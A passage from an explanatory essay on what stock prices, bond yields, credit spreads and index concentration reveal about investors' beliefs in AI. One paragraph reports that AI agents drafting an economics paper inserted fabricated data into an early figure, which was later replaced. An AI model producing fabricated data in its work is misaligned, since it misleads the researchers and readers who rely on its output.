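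Debt also makes investors' loss of confidence look larger than it is. Suppose a company's data centres are worth $100 billion and it owes $60 billion, so its shares are worth $40 billion. If investors lower their estimate of the data centres' value by 20%, the shares lose half their value. Without the debt, they would lose only 20%. Oracle's and CoreWeave's shares could therefore have halved even if investors had become only moderately more pessimistic about what data centres will earn.

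## Why a high price need not mean high expected profits

Anyone who takes a high share price as a sign that investors expect high AI profits assumes that the return they require hasn't changed. A lower required return raises the price too, even if traders have pooled all their knowledge and made no mistakes. The formula for payments that start at D next year and grow at a rate g forever shows how large the effect can be:

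price = D / (r − g)

Suppose a share will pay $3 next year and investors expect that payment to grow 5% a year forever. If they require a return of 8%, the share is worth $3 / (0.08 − 0.05), or $100. If they require 7%, it is worth $3 / (0.07 − 0.05), or $150. The price is 50% higher, although expected profits are the same. An outsider who still assumes 8% would wrongly conclude that investors now expect a payment of $4.50 next year, or growth of 6% a year.

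The effect gets stronger as r and g get closer, so shares in fast-growing companies are the most sensitive to changes in r. A further cut in r from 7% to 6% would double the price to $300.

### News about profits and news about discount rates

John Campbell and Robert Shiller worked out in 1988 how to divide price movements between the two causes. They started from something close to an accounting identity. If someone buys shares at an unusually high multiple of dividends, either dividends will grow fast, the buyer will earn a low return, or a later buyer will pay an even higher multiple. Multiples can't rise forever, so whether or not investors are rational, a high price has to be followed by fast dividend growth or low returns.

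In *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns* (1991), Campbell applied the same logic to surprises:

unexpected return ≈ news about dividend growth − news about future returns

Each kind of news is the sum of the revisions to investors' expectations for all later years, with slightly less weight on each year than on the one before. Lasting changes in the required return therefore affect the price much more than brief ones. If the required return rises by one percentage point and the increase fades by a fifth each year, the price immediately falls by about 4%.

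Nobody can observe these expectations directly, so Campbell estimated them from past data. He attributed a third of the variance in monthly US stock returns from 1927 to 1988 to news about dividends, a third to news about future returns, and the last third to the tendency of bad dividend news to coincide with higher required returns. Using postwar data, Campbell and John Ammer (1993) found that news about future returns was the main influence on stock returns.

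Long Chen and Xinlei Zhao (2009) showed in *Return Decomposition* that the split between news about future returns and news about dividends can change considerably with the variables used to forecast returns. The usual method estimates the news about returns and attributes the rest to dividends, so a poor forecast of returns distorts both estimates.

Ricardo De la O and Sean Myers (2021) instead used surveys of analysts and company finance chiefs to measure expectations in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*. Expected dividend growth accounted for at least 93% of the movement in the S&P 500's price-to-dividend ratio, and expected returns for very little. Yet high prices did not reliably predict faster dividend growth. If the people surveyed think like the investors who set prices, high prices do show that investors expect high profits, but they are weaker evidence of actual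 profits because those expectations are often wrong.

A single company's share price usually moves more on news about profits than on changes in the return investors require, because much profit news is specific to the company, while changes in required returns tend to affect many shares at once. It is harder to tell which of the two has moved the prices of AI shares as a group, and news about AI may also change the return investors require. *Progress and peril*, a chapter of the 2026 annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, describes a surge in global risk appetite in 2025, "fuelled by AI optimism". When investors are more willing to take risks, they accept a lower premium for doing so, so good news about AI can raise share prices by more than it raises expected profits.

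### Buying AI shares as insurance

People buy fire insurance even though they expect to lose money on it, because it pays out when they need money most. Someone whose job AI threatens might buy AI shares for the same reason. Economists call this hedging demand.

Suppose a share will pay $200 if an AI breakthrough happens within a year, which has a 10% chance, and $100 if it doesn't. Its expected payment is $110. A worker who would lose part of her income in a breakthrough might value an extra dollar three times as much then as she would otherwise. She compares 0.1 × 3 with 0.9 × 1, and so prices the share as if the breakthrough had a 25% chance. If a safe payment of $110 costs $110, she will pay up to

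0.75 × $100 + 0.25 × $200 = $125

She loses 12% on average, but buying was not a mistake. An analyst who ignores the value of the insurance will wrongly infer from the $125 price that investors expect a payment of $125.

In *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns* (2012), Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas applied this idea to innovation in general. New companies take business from existing ones, and people can't insure themselves against this by buying shares in companies that don't exist yet. They buy existing growth stocks as a partial substitute, which raises those stocks' prices and lowers their expected returns.

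Andrew Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, adapts the argument to a sudden AI breakthrough. His model has a typical household, which trades on the stock market, and a group of AI owners, whose private stakes the household can't buy. Each year there is a small chance of a breakthrough, after which:

- The economy's total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before.
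- AI stocks go from 15% of all dividends to 32%. Since total dividends also rise by 50%, AI dividends become 3.2 times as large.
- Other stocks' dividends become only 1.2 times as large.

Chen assumes a household is risk-averse enough that, after losing a quarter of its consumption, it values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before. AI stocks therefore pay the most when the household most wants the money. The table gives the resulting price-dividend ratios (the share price divided by the yearly dividend).

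| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | AI stocks | Other stocks | AI ratio divided by the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1%, and one breakthrough in five causes human extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

With no chance of a breakthrough, AI stocks and other stocks would both trade at about 9.5 times their dividends. A 1% chance each year would make AI stocks twice as expensive as others relative to their dividends. The possibility of extinction reduces the gap, because shares are no use as insurance against an event that kills their owners.

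Part of the doubling reflects higher expected profits, since a breakthrough raises AI dividends far more than other dividends. If the household valued a dollar equally before and after a breakthrough, the ratios at a 1% chance would be about 11.8 and 9.7, and AI stocks would be only about 1.2 times as expensive as other stocks. So on Chen's assumptions, most of the premium comes from the value of AI stocks as insurance.

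The model shows that demand for AI shares as a hedge could be large, but it provides no evidence that investors actually buy them for that reason. Chen assumes values for the chance of a breakthrough and the household's loss, and the results are very sensitive to both. In a more extreme version, where total consumption grows tenfold but the household's own consumption halves, the insurance is worth more than any finite price.

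The model also matches actual prices poorly. It implies a safe interest rate of about 10% a year after inflation, and even its AI stocks are cheaper relative to dividends than the S&P 500, which traded at more than 80 times dividends at the end of 2025. Chen cites as supporting evidence that the Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but concedes that faster earnings growth explains part of the difference.

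The most questionable assumption in Chen's model is that the typical investor loses from a breakthrough. The richest tenth of American households own most of the country's shares. If they expect AI to make them richer, an extra dollar will matter less to them after a breakthrough, and they will pay less for AI shares than the expected profits would justify. The model also assumes that investors share the same beliefs and that no new companies enter the market. Researchers could test its prediction that the premium should shrink as the public gains access to private AI companies. AI shares fell after Anthropic's listing in November, but there were too many other reasons for the fall to count it as confirmation.

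AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote a page-and-a-half outline and 25 tests, and agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted and revised the paper in a loop. He then chose the best of five drafts, ran it through more of the loop and corrected a few errors by hand. An early version of the opening figure used fabricated data, which a later round replaced. Chen says one of the three propositions is incorrect as written because of a flaw in his outline. That proposition concerns whether households would block AI development and doesn't affect the prices.

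The numbers in the table follow from the assumptions. But at a 1% chance, the paper's simplified formula would give AI stocks a ratio of about 76 instead of 26.5, because it multiplies AI dividends by as much at every later breakthrough as at the first.

### What interest rates might show

Share prices mix expected profits with required returns, so some economists have looked for beliefs about AI in government bonds, whose payments don't depend on any company's profits. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the case in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Either belief should therefore reduce saving and raise real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. In the simplest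 version of the theory,

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ measures how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later. σ measures how willing they are to postpone consumption in return for interest. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the economy within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

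But interest rates barely respond to outcomes that investors think possible but unlikely. Suppose growth is 2%, so the real interest rate is 3%, and growth might jump to 30% in twenty years. If investors were certain of the jump, a 30-year bond would yield about 12% a year after inflation. If they gave it an even chance, the yield would be about 5%, and if they gave it one chance in ten, 3.3%. Investors would hardly need the bond's payment if the jump made them enormously rich, so the bond's price depends almost entirely on the case where the jump doesn't happen. By contrast, a one-in-ten chance of gigantic profits can account for most of a share's price. So low interest rates and high AI share prices are compatible if investors think an economic transformation is possible but unlikely.

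The evidence for the theory is moderate. Chow and colleagues compared real yields on countries' inflation-linked bonds with professional forecasts of ten-year growth. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, real yields tended to rise by 0.4 to 1 point. But changes in the forecasts accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in yields, so yields must also depend on many other things.

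Several of those other things have recently pushed yields up. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that in May, 30-year US government bond yields reached their highest level since 2007. Analysts blamed inflation fears, changing expectations of Federal Reserve policy and the AI building boom. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) explains that AI companies' borrowing can raise yields even if nobody expects faster growth, because it adds to the supply of long-term bonds that investors have to absorb. The ECB attributes the rise in long-term yields to inflation and worries about government finances. High yields are therefore weak evidence that investors now expect AI to transform the economy.

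The same formula shows why Chow and colleagues distrust share prices as a measure of beliefs about AI. If faster growth raises the interest rate by more than the increase in growth, share prices fall. Suppose ρ is 3%, dividends across the market grow as fast as consumption, and expected growth doubles from 2% to 4%.

| σ | Required return before and after | r − g before and after | Change in share prices |
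| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4%, then 5% | 2%, then 1% | +100% |
| 1 | 5%, then 7% | 3%, then 3% | None |
| 0.5 | 7%, then 11% | 5%, then 7% | −29% |

Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1. (Chow and colleagues' draft reverses this condition, but its numerical example is right.) The table describes the whole stock market, and AI companies could still gain at the expense of other companies. Even so, the same good news about growth could double share prices or cut them by more than a quarter.

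AI may also raise the return investors require from shares. Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter (2026) infer from technology companies' capital expenditure and industry forecasts that expected long-term growth is about 7% a year, with substantial risk. In their model, this raises the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point and the premium for holding shares by about three points. In the opening example, raising the required return from 8% to 11.5% would cut the share's price from $100 to $46, unless investors also expected higher profits. If investors do require this higher return, today's AI share prices imply much higher expected profits than an analyst using an ordinary discount rate would calculate.

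Theories differ even on whether AI should raise or lower the safe interest rate. Caleb Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, whose abstract Marginal Revolution (2026) reproduces, describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe rate falls to nearly zero, and the premium for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that expecting transformative AI could raise interest rates considerably.

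### Bond yields around AI releases

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how bond yields move when news about AI arrives. The July 2026 version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. American government bond yields fell around the releases, contrary to the prediction of Chow and colleagues. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts sometimes get early access to a model.

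Many other events moved bonds in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the pattern could be due to chance. They repeated the analysis 5,000 times using random dates from the same years. For windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the probability of getting a result that extreme by chance was about 4%, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. For windows of 30 days it was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

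The pattern was stronger for releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi classified each release by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Around 17 of the releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and yields fell clearly. Around the other 13, it moved later, and yields showed no significant change. One possible reason yields didn't rise around these 13 is that the releases weren't really disappointing, since forecasters' average estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2040 still rose slightly.

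In a standard model with a single typical investor, falling yields mean that people expect slower growth in consumption, or think extreme outcomes such as extinction or limitless abundance are less likely. A change in the chance of those extremes can't explain the fall on its own, because the price of inflation-linked bonds relative to ordinary bonds also changed. Both kinds of bond would become equally worthless in either extreme, so a change in that chance alone should not affect their relative price.

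The size of the effect is hard to believe under this interpretation. Each release would have to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 1.5 points over 30 releases. Few people think ChatGPT and its successors have made investors that gloomy about growth. Economists have proposed several other explanations:

- **Who gains.** AI may enrich people who own shares while lowering the future income of people who hold safe bonds. The second group then saves more, and yields fall even though the economy is expected to grow faster. This is how Maresca's 2026 model works.
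- **Saving by the rich.** Ricardo Caballero argues that gains from AI go mainly to wealthy households, which save a large part of them. The extra saving pushes interest rates down and helps to support high share prices.
- **Government finances.** Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending, which makes government debt safer.
- **Fear of displacement.** If people fear a breakthrough that would cost them income, they may buy safe bonds for protection as well as AI shares.

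The argument about government finances comes from Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Using official estimates of how US tax revenue and spending respond to growth, they calculate that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points faster each year, US government debt becomes worth $1.3 trillion more, on a total of about $32 trillion. Yields should then fall by about 70 basis points (they give 101 elsewhere in the paper). A fall of ten basis points would therefore need only a very small improvement in expected growth.

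Their explanation would make falling yields good news about AI. But it depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue, and Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default around the releases. That price probably should have changed if investors had come to see the debt as safer.

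*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) raises a more basic doubt. Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning outsiders can't download them. Björkegren added releases of open models, such as Meta's Llama, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about ten basis points around closed releases but rose by about the same amount around open ones, and the overall effect was close to zero. Investors may think that closed models mostly enrich their owners while open ones spread the gains. But the two kinds of model use similar technology, so the opposite movements could also come from other news that happened to coincide with the releases. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which undermines the idea that yields respond to the pace of AI progress.

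Even a small change in yields can matter for AI shares. If the required return falls by 0.1 percentage points, a share with a three-point gap between r and g gains about 3.4%, while one with a five-point gap gains about 2%. Borri and colleagues found that the most AI-exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% around major releases, which is close to this 1.4-point difference. Lower discount rates could therefore explain part of the 1.7%, although Borri and colleagues measured it over five days and yields fell over several weeks.

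Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia around the releases, but investors may still have reacted to them. Nvidia's share price often moves by more than 10% in six weeks for unrelated reasons, so an average effect of 2% or 3% over 30 releases would be very hard to detect.

### What lenders' prices add

A company's bonds avoid some of these problems, because their yields can be compared with those of government bonds of the same maturity. Subtracting the government yield largely removes the effect of changes in the safe interest rate, so the difference, called the credit spread, mainly reflects the risk that the company won't repay.

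Lenders share in a company's losses but not in its largest gains, so bonds and shares can react to the same news in opposite ways. Suppose a company owes $60 and is certain to be worth $100. Lenders will get $60 and shareholders $40. If the company then bets everything on AI, with an even chance of being worth $200 or $20, its average value rises to $110. Shareholders now get $140 or nothing, an average of $70, while lenders get $60 or $20, an average of $40. The shares gain 75% and the debt loses a third of its value. A wide credit spread is therefore evidence that the company may not survive, but weak evidence of how much it will earn if it does.

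Spreads differ widely among AI borrowers. In September, MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reported that spreads were very low for the highest-rated companies, but that many hyperscalers' spreads had begun to rise towards the levels typical of companies with sound credit ratings. Oracle's debt looks much riskier. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, which summarises a Reuters report, put the cost of insuring it against default for five years at a record 384.87 basis points a year on 4 December, or about $38,500 a year for every $1 million of debt. S&P rates Oracle one notch above junk, the category for risky borrowers.

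A common formula converts this price into a probability of default:

probability = 1 − e^(−spread × years / (1 − recovery))

If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the result for Oracle is

1 − e^(−0.0385 × 5 / 0.6) ≈ 27% over five years

The true probability is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking on risk, especially risk that would hit them in a general slump. Investors who want protection against an AI crash can also buy insurance on Oracle's debt, even if they have never lent to the company, and their demand would push the price above what Oracle's own risk justifies.

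Oracle's shares fell 7.8% on the same day, after reports that OpenAI, one of its largest customers, had missed a quarterly revenue goal by nearly 20%. If investors had only become less certain about Oracle's future, without lowering their average estimate of the company's value, the shares should have done better than the debt, as in the $60 example. Since both lost value, investors probably lowered their estimate of what the business is worth. But Oracle has to pay its lenders on fixed dates, so it could default if OpenAI's money arrives too late, even though the data centres might eventually earn a good return for a later owner.

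## What it means that a few AI companies dominate stock indexes

People who cite the stock market as evidence about AI often mean a whole index, not one company's shares or bonds. Bianco's *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (2026) counts 41 AI-related companies, which made up 48.68% of the index's value in October. Whether this share shows, as some argue, that investors believe in AI depends on how companies get their weight in an index.

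### How an index becomes concentrated

A company's weight in the S&P 500 is the value of its publicly tradable shares divided by the value of all such shares in the index. A fund that tracks the index keeps 8% of its money in a company with a weight of 8%. If the company's share price rises, its weight and the fund's holding grow together, so the fund doesn't have to buy more shares.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* (2025) reports that the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) gained 58% from 8 April 2025, while the rest of the S&P 500 gained 24%. If the seven started with 30% of the index, their new weight was

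0.30 × 1.58 / (0.30 × 1.58 + 0.70 × 1.24) ≈ 35%

The usual measure of index concentration is the combined weight of the ten largest companies. For the same month in the summer of 2026, Chase's *The ‘Magnificent Seven’ effect* (2026) puts it at about 38% and Greenberg's *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (2026) puts it at 43%. Carlson's *It's a Concentrated World* (2026) gives 17% for 2015.

Another measure, the effective number of companies, takes every weight into account:

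effective number = 1 / (sum of squared weights)

The effective number of companies in an index is one divided by the sum of their squared weights. For 500 companies with equal weights, it is 500. If ten companies instead have 4% each and the other 490 share the remaining 60% equally, the ten contribute 10 × 0.04², or 0.016, to the sum, and the 490 contribute only about 0.0007. The effective number is then about 60, so the index is about as concentrated as one with 60 equally weighted companies. If the ten still total 40% but range from 8% down to 1%, the effective number falls to about 46, even though the combined weight of the top ten is unchanged.

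### Share of value and share of profits

A group of companies' large weight in an index shows special optimism about them only if it is large compared with their share of profits. According to MEXC's *Big Tech's valuation to earnings gap raises serious valuation concerns* (2025), a reposted press report, the ECB's November 2025 review found that big technology companies made up 31.1% of the S&P 500's value but only 20.8% of its earnings. The review itself says the five largest companies make up around 30% of the index's value, which is at least consistent with the first figure.

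These shares show how expensive the group was compared with everyone else:

(31.1 / 20.8) / (68.9 / 79.2) ≈ 1.72

Investors were paying 72% more for a dollar of big technology companies' profits than for a dollar of other companies' profits. That could be sensible, because the gap would close in about six years if the technology companies' profits grew 10% faster each year than the others' and relative share prices stayed the same.

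By September 2026 the gap had apparently closed. Carlson cites a J.P. Morgan chart in which the ten largest companies have almost 40% of the index's value and almost 40% of its earnings. The two comparisons cover different groups, since not all of the ten largest are technology companies, but profits had also risen sharply. Gupta and Roberts (2026) report in *U.S. earnings are exceptional. Stocks are playing catch-up* that S&P 500 earnings grew by nearly 52% in a year, or about 32% without one-time investment gains at two of the largest companies.

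Those gains affect the comparison a lot. Suppose the index's earnings were 152, including 20 of investment gains at the ten largest companies. If those ten earned 40% of the total, they earned about 61, or 41 without the gains, which is only 31% of the remaining 132.

| Group | Share of value | Share of earnings | Price per dollar of earnings, compared with other companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
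| Big technology companies, November 2025 | 31.1% | 20.8% | 72% higher |
| Ten largest, September 2026 | 40% | 40% | The same |
| Ten largest, without the investment gains | 40% | 31% | 48% higher |

The last row is only a rough estimate, because the chart may use earnings over a full year, which would reduce the effect of a single quarter's gains. Still, it suggests investors remain somewhat more hopeful about the largest companies than about the rest. If the second row were right, investors would be paying no extra for the largest companies' growth, and those companies' large weight would mostly reflect profits they already make.

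Carlson and Chase both argue that concentration is less worrying when profits support it. That is a fair answer to the claim that the largest companies' shares must be overpriced, but it is not evidence that AI spending will pay off, because some of those profits come from that spending.

### Earlier peaks

Today's S&P 500 is considerably more concentrated than it was at the height of the dot-com boom, when, according to the fund manager Aristotle Capital, the ten largest companies made up about 27% of the index. Concentration also peaked around 1964, 1973 and 2020, though it soon rose above the 2020 peak. The index did well after two of the four peaks and badly after the other two.

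| Starting point | Change in the S&P 500 over the next four years, without dividends |
| --- | --- |
| End of 1964 | +23% |
| End of 1972 | −9% |
| March 2000 | −25% |
| August 2020 | +61% |

Four cases can't establish a pattern, and investors can recognise a peak only afterwards. Carlson first wrote in 2018 about investors' worries over concentration, and anyone who sold then because of those worries missed most of the later rise.

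Carlson also cites Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan, who found that the S&P 500 had above-average returns while concentration was rising and below-average returns while it was falling. This is nearly true by arithmetic, because when the largest companies do well, they pull up both the index and their own weight in it. The finding would help an investor only if they knew in advance which way concentration would move.

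Railways are the most extreme American example, falling from about 63% of the stock market's value in 1900 to less than 1% today. Yet Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, who compile long-run records of share returns, found that railway shares beat the American market over that period. The industry's weight shrank largely because companies in new industries joined the market, which didn't hurt railway shareholders. Investors who buy an industry's shares at the peak of its dominance can therefore earn good returns even if it later loses nearly all of its weight.

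Bianco finds that AI's share of the index exceeds every earlier peak on a Bank of America chart except that of the railways. But the comparison is inconsistent, because Bianco replaced the bank's figure for the current boom with one for his own 41-company group and left the earlier groups as they were. His group includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Adding such suppliers to the earlier groups would have raised those peaks too.

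### Does a large weight show that the market believes in AI?

A company's index weight is calculated from share prices, so it contains no information about AI that the prices don't. If someone has already taken the high share prices of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet into account, and then becomes more confident that AI investment will pay off because these companies dominate the index, they are counting the same evidence twice.

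A weight can also be misleading because it depends on other companies' share prices. Suppose AI companies are worth $24 trillion and other companies $36 trillion, which gives AI 40% of the index. If fear of a recession cuts the other companies' value to $24 trillion and AI companies' value stays the same, AI's weight rises to 50%, although investors have become no more optimistic about AI.

Bianco took the list of 41 companies from Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan and counted each company's whole value, including its older businesses. If those older businesses made up half of the group's value, AI would account for only about a quarter of the index.

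It is tempting to reason that even if one company's share price is weak evidence, dozens of high prices together must be strong evidence. In the first section's made-up example, high prices had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which raised a 50% estimate to 62%. Ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength would have a combined likelihood ratio of

1.6^10 ≈ 110

and would raise the estimate to 99%. But the prices of ten AI companies are not independent. If investors are too hopeful about how much businesses will pay for AI, they will overprice all ten.

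When n estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten companies provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent estimates. Their combined likelihood ratio would be roughly 1.6^1.8, or 2.3, which would raise the estimated probability to about 70% instead of 99%. Adding the other 31 companies would hardly change this result, because all 41 together provide only as much evidence as about 1.95 independent estimates.

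The true correlation is unknown, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Some of these companies are each other's customers, investors or both, and the ECB suggested in 2025 that these dealings might be supporting their earnings growth. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) found that concentration and the connections among the largest technology companies had increased further, though most of them were still meeting or beating earnings expectations. If one large customer cut its spending, profits would fall at several of these companies, so their successes are not fully independent evidence.

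### Funds that buy without judging

Index fund managers buy shares without assessing what they are worth. An index fund holds a lot of Nvidia because other people's trades have raised Nvidia's market value. Buying shares this way, called passive investing, therefore isn't evidence that investors expect AI to pay off. At the end of 2025, index funds held $19.4 trillion, compared with $16.0 trillion in funds whose managers pick investments, according to the Clark Center's *Passive Support?*, a report on a poll of finance economists.

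In the simplest theory, index funds don't distort the prices that other investors set. If a fund receives new money and buys 0.1% of every company's shares, its buying shouldn't change the price of one company relative to another. Some economists think that such buying moves prices anyway, both for the whole market and for the largest companies in particular.

Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen made the argument about the whole market in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021). Many large funds must keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares. Suppose all shares belong to funds that must keep 80% in shares and 20% in bonds or cash, and together they hold $80 of shares and $20 of bonds. Savers now add $1. The funds try to put 80 cents of it into shares, but the only sellers are other funds with the same rule, so the price rises until shares are again 80% of the total.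 Bonds and cash now come to $21, so the shares must be worth $84. Trying to buy 80 cents' worth of shares has raised their total value by $4, or $5 for every dollar the funds tried to put into shares.

Real investors have more freedom than this, but Gabaix and Koijen also estimated about $5 from American data. They based this on unusual purchases and sales by large groups of investors, and tried to separate those trades from news that would have moved prices anyway. If they are right, a rise in retirement saving could push up share prices considerably even if nobody raised their profit forecasts. They call this the inelastic markets hypothesis because it implies that investors are slow to sell when prices rise.

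Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng, in *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, explain why the largest companies might gain the most when index funds buy more shares. Suppose index funds want another 1% of every company, and other traders have to supply the shares by selling short. The traders would have to short $100 million of shares in a $10 billion company and $40 billion in a $4 trillion company. If news specific to each company typically moves its shares by 30% a year, they risk about $30 million on the small company and $12 billion on the large one. They can bet against many small companies at once, so good and bad news largely cancel out, but few other bets are big enough to offset a $12 billion risk. They will therefore sell the large company's shares only at a noticeably higher price.

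In their model, money moving into index funds raises large companies' share prices most when those shares are already overpriced. Traders who have bet against such a share face bigger swings in dollars as its price rises, so some buy it back, which raises the price further. The whole market can rise even if no new money arrives and savers only switch from other funds to index funds. Consistent with the model, the S&P 500's largest companies had the highest returns and the biggest increases in volatility after money flowed into funds that track the index. In an ECB analysis, Siciliano (2024) more cautiously warns that passive funds may increase concentration and make share prices move together more.

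### Giant listings and index rules

The question has become more urgent as very large AI companies have joined the stock market. The ECB devoted a special feature of its November 2026 review to it, Scommegna's *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (2026). An IPO (initial public offering) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Mealha's *The ECB draws parallels between the AI boom and the dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB warned that a wave of large IPOs could be a sign of the exuberance that appears late in a boom.

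Index providers have changed their rules for these companies. Since May, the largest newly listed companies have been able to join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days instead of 12 months, according to the investment site RankiaPro. Nasdaq also dropped its requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares be available for the public to trade. It now bases the weight of companies below that level on a multiple of the percentage available. If only 4% of the shares in SpaceX, the rocket company that S&P counts among the big AI spenders, were available to trade, its weight would be based on 12% of its value.

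Suppose funds that track the index own 5% of every other company in it. To match SpaceX's weight, they would need 5% of 12%, or 0.6%, of all SpaceX shares, which is 15% of the shares available to the public. So an index rule can increase demand for a company's shares even if no investor has changed their mind about the company.

Owen Lamont, who studied the mispricing of Palm in 2000 and now manages investments at Acadian Asset Management, told the trade publication Investment Officer that waiving the rules was a "bad idea". He argues that index funds will have to buy before prices have formed properly, while short selling is still difficult and the banks that arranged the sale are still supporting the price. Miller argued that optimists set the price under roughly these conditions.

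Others think the effect is small. Aristotle Capital estimates that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would together start at only 0.5% to 1.8% of the S&P 500, which has kept its old entry rules, and that index funds would initially have to buy $15 billion to $30 billion of their shares. That is far less than the $1 trillion in market value that Nvidia gained on the day Jensen Huang returned. Portfolio Adviser's *2026 AI mega-IPOs* puts the total expected supply of new shares at about 1% of the US market's value, which is below the long-term average.

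But the effect should grow. Insiders usually have to wait some months before selling, and as they sell, more shares become available and the companies' index weights rise. Aristotle expects the three to reach 4.5% to 7% of the S&P 500 within two years, and index funds to buy $50 billion to $75 billion or more of their shares.

There are also reasons to doubt that each dollar invested adds a lasting $5 of value. New money and higher prices often have the same cause, such as good news about profits, and no statistical method perfectly separates the effect of the money from the effect of the news. High prices also encourage companies to sell new shares, which should eventually bring prices down. Companies may already be responding this way. The Financial Times' *Wall Street’s IPO boom threatens era of shrinking US stock supply* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the supply of American shares,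 after shrinking since 2003, will be almost flat in 2026, and that more new shares will arrive in 2027. Established technology companies are also considering share sales to pay for AI, according to the article.

Passive investing is a poor explanation of why AI companies in particular became so large. Index funds also own Walmart and Exxon, and the same inflows should have helped any company of similar size. The difference must have come from other investors' enthusiasm for AI or from the companies' profits. Passive investing may then have amplified it. That makes a high index weight somewhat more likely even if AI spending fails, so a high weight is somewhat weaker evidence that the spending will succeed.

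### A few companies create most of the wealth

A healthy stock market can be just as lopsided, so concentration alone doesn't prove there is a bubble. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 25,300 American companies whose shares traded at some time between 1926 and 2016. He calculated how much richer each company had made its shareholders than if they had held Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. These differences added up to about $35 trillion. The best 4% of companies accounted for all of it, since the rest together only matched Treasury bills. Five companies, including Apple and Microsoft, accounted for a tenth.

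Luck and compounding can produce this pattern even if no company is better than any other and every share price is correct. Imagine 1,024 companies that each start out worth $1 billion. Every few years, each company's value either doubles or halves, with equal probability. After ten rounds, typically one company has doubled every time and is worth $1,024 billion, and ten have doubled nine times and halved once, so they are worth $256 billion each. Together, the companies are worth about $9,500 billion, and the ten largest make up 35% of that, nearly the same share as the ten largest companies have in the S&P 500.

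Other countries' markets also suggest that concentration is normal. In a comparison by Cembalest that Carlson reproduces, only Japan and India have less concentrated stock markets than the United States. In South Korea, the ten largest companies make up about 80% of the market, and two of them make up almost half. Smaller countries' markets are more concentrated partly because they have fewer large companies, so one successful company can dominate the market.

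Bessembinder's winners are known only in hindsight, so his finding doesn't mean that today's largest companies will also create most of the wealth in future. Their size comes from past gains. In the example with 1,024 companies, the $1,024 billion company is as likely as any other to lose half its value in the next round.

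## What analysts' price targets add

Analysts at banks and brokerage firms usually each follow a dozen or two companies in one industry. For each company, they publish a rating such as "buy" or "hold", forecasts of earnings per share, and a price target, which is a forecast of the share's price, usually twelve months ahead. When a news story reports that Wall Street expects Nvidia to rise by 40%, it normally means that the average target is 40% above the current price. Analysts often start from the market price when they set their targets, which makes the targets less useful as a second opinion on that price.

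### How an analyst makes a target

The most common method needs only two numbers:

target = forecast earnings per share × chosen multiple

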